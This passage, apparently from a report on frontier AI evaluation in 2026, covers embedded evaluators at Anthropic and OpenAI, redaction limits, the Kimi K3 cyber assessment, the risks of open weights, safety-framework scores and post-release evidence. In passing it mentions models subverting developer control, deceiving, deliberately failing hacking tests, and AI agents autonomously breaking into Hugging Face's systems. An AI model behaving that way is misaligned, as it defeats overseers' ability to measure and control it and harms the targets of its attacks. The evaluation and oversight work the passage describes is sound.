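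Deep access also makes the evaluator a target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Attackers who can't get into a large AI company might try a small nonprofit that holds the same secrets. Working on the company's premises and equipment is therefore safer, but it makes evaluators depend on the company even more.

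### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a month-long pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, frontier companies went further and promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced these arrangements:

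| Evaluator | Company | People and time | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Risks from building and using Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | One large training run at first | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
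| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Ongoing | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and who own no shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

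OpenAI's terms are narrower. They give each evaluator the access that an agreed assessment needs, and they let OpenAI ask for redactions. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it considers this right to explain its limits essential.

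NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot. Goodfire's part looks to him like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concentrates on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the four OpenAI projects measures hacking ability, but the work could still affect judgements about a model's cyber capability, since it may help show whether the model failed a hacking test on purpose. The public still depends mainly on AISI, Irregular and a US government centre for evidence of hacking ability.

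The clearest example of inside access changing a threshold judgement concerns automated AI research, not hacking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private one METR could read. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private one, it conceded that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

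The public, in turn, can't check METR's reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported in a related study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving that the company had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

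A harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, they have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. The staffing was indeed small, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on METR's study at Anthropic for eleven weeks. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold after Gyges wrote in September, so the ties evidently don't prevent criticism. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't delay a release.

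### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, a joint team from the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and said it would publish the weights by July 27. The team reported on July 23, while Moonshot could still reconsider publishing them.

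It used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It switched off the safeguards surrounding the US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
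| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that finished The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 failed to complete any exploit. The US averages are for unnamed models, and the US ExploitBench score comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

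The team called its results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the team could run. It also placed each model on a single scale of cyber ability, where 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. An increase of that size would raise a model's success rate on a task from 50 percent to about 91 percent. Kimi K3's margin of error was wider than the other models' because its position on the scale depended on ExploitBench alone.

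The counts in the table also leave considerable uncertainty. By the usual formula for a run of failures, 0 of 41 is compatible with a success rate of up to 7 percent on similar flaws. One success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading models, but ten attempts are too few to show whether it would finish the network rarely or almost half the time.

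Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the gap narrowing on some long operations. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, but by July Kimi K3 could solve part of it. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly more reliable.

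### Why open weights change the decision

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control of them, so even a model well below the frontier can be unsafe to publish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous abilities.

If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, twenty independent attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. The developer of a closed model can block accounts that make repeated attempts, but nobody can stop an attacker who has open weights from doing so. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on its range with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so twenty at that price would cost about $920. A real network with alert defenders would be harder to attack, but the attacker can choose a network without them.

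In the formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake, the permanence of releasing weights raises M, the harm of going without precautions, so a smaller probability of danger is enough to justify holding them back. Unnecessary caution also gives up benefits that AISI points out, since open models let people keep their data private, adapt the model and do safety research that requires the weights.

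A developer can also try to reduce a model's hacking ability before publishing it. Moonshot said in October that it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and it released the weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither finished the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore still had a great deal of hacking ability, and outsiders can try to restore what Moonshot removed by training the published weights further.

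Developers of closed models have to account for how quickly open models catch up. AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has roughly held. Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare before attackers can get something similar without restrictions.

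### How well frameworks connect thresholds to evidence

Outsiders can examine a company's written framework without access to its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

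Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored only 39 percent on risk analysis, the lowest such score for any category. This category includes the connection between thresholds and evidence. To meet the criteria, a company must state how much risk it accepts, choose a measurable sign that a model is approaching that level, and specify how strong the safeguards must then be. It must also explain why those safeguards are enough, using a model of how the harm would happen. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk, and many used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Without such conditions, an outsider could know all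 of a model's test results and still be unable to predict what the company would decide.

The companies' best reply is that the science is changing quickly and any method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety may be equally valid, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum had written that April. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI paused work on Astra under a framework that doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The study's criteria build on a proposal by Campos, one of its co-authors, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose points.

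This is a good defence of general wording, as long as the company publishes what the words mean before each round of testing. But the study found that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification, which the need for flexibility doesn't explain. Its scores are also out of date, since Anthropic has replaced its top-scoring policy.

### Evidence that appears only after release

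Millions of users try things that no test team would think of. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour, but wrote that its confidence rested partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

Such a quiet period is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has reached a cyber threshold. If a model over the threshold would cause a detected incident within those weeks 90 percent of the time, and a model below it never would, a quiet period lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If detection is harder and the 90 percent figure is instead 30 percent, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. Competent intruders try to stay hidden, so the smaller drop is probably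 more realistic for hacking.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face shows that a single incident can bear on an earlier judgement. No criminal was involved, so the intrusion is evidence of what models can do by themselves rather than of misuse. The Decoder first reported that Hugging Face had fended off the attack, but later accounts established that the models had got in. A developer may have to take precautions based on the first report and revise its conclusions when the logs are available.

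OpenAI had ruled out the Critical level for Sol in June, partly because Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets in tests. A month later, an internal model of about Sol's size was the main model in the intrusion. That makes failure on a simulated network weaker evidence that a model would fail on a real one. The finding on Sol could still be correct, because that model was a different one, the agents shared their discoveries, and it isn't clear that the systems were hardened in OpenAI's sense.

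A direct check would be to rebuild the attack route in a sandbox and give Sol the same tools, time and means of communication. If Sol succeeded, OpenAI would have to withdraw the rule-out or say which condition of the threshold the attack didn't meet. Repeated failures would strengthen the rule-out.

A report that a criminal used a model shows that someone was interested, but it changes the capability judgement only if investigators can tell which steps the model performed and whether the attacker could have done them with other tools. Developers can check their logs if the model is closed, but they usually have none if it is open.

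Users also find flaws in the safeguards. A reliable way around a model's refusals does not change the capability finding, provided that the testers had removed the refusals, but any decision to release the model because of those refusals is no longer justified until the developer repairs them. When users find serious vulnerabilities in other people's software with the model's help, the discoveries are evidence of the model's ability, and the developer should ask how much guidance the users gave.

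When a better harness becomes available, evaluators should repeat the tests that the model failed, starting with those closest to the threshold. If the model now passes, the earlier failure was due to the old tools. AISI expects that it slightly underestimated the open models in this way, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

How a rival model affects a threshold decision depends on the threshold's baseline. If an equally capable open model appears, a developer that measures uplift against current tools may reasonably relax its safeguards, but a finding under OpenAI's Critical definition would not change. The developer should also check whether the rival supplies a skill that its own model lacks.

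### Expiry dates, triggers and legal duties

A developer can give a rule-out an expiry date by estimating how long its safety margin will last. In the earlier example, the model scored 38 against a danger mark of 50, with a possible error of 5 points, and better harnesses were adding about 8 points in six months. At a steady pace, the remaining margin would last:

(50 − 38 − 5) / (8 / 6) = 5.25 months

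Improvements often come soon after release, so a careful developer might set the clearance to expire after three months. It should lapse automatically, and the developer should then treat the model as possibly over the threshold until someone has tested it again. Otherwise a busy company can keep postponing the new test.

Some events should start a reassessment sooner. The developer could list them in advance: further training, new tools or internet access, a harness that raises the score by more than 3 points, or a confirmed attack in which the model performed a step that testers thought it couldn't. For each event, the developer should name who starts the review and which tests to repeat.

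Expiry dates are much less useful for open-weight models, because a later test can only help warn defenders and inform the decision on the next model.

The law now requires some revision. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. They must also send the EU's AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

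California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must also describe what triggers an update. These requirements apply to the framework, and the law sets no expiry date for findings about a particular model.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule may discourage precise commitments, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to retest every three months than a promise to retest "as appropriate".
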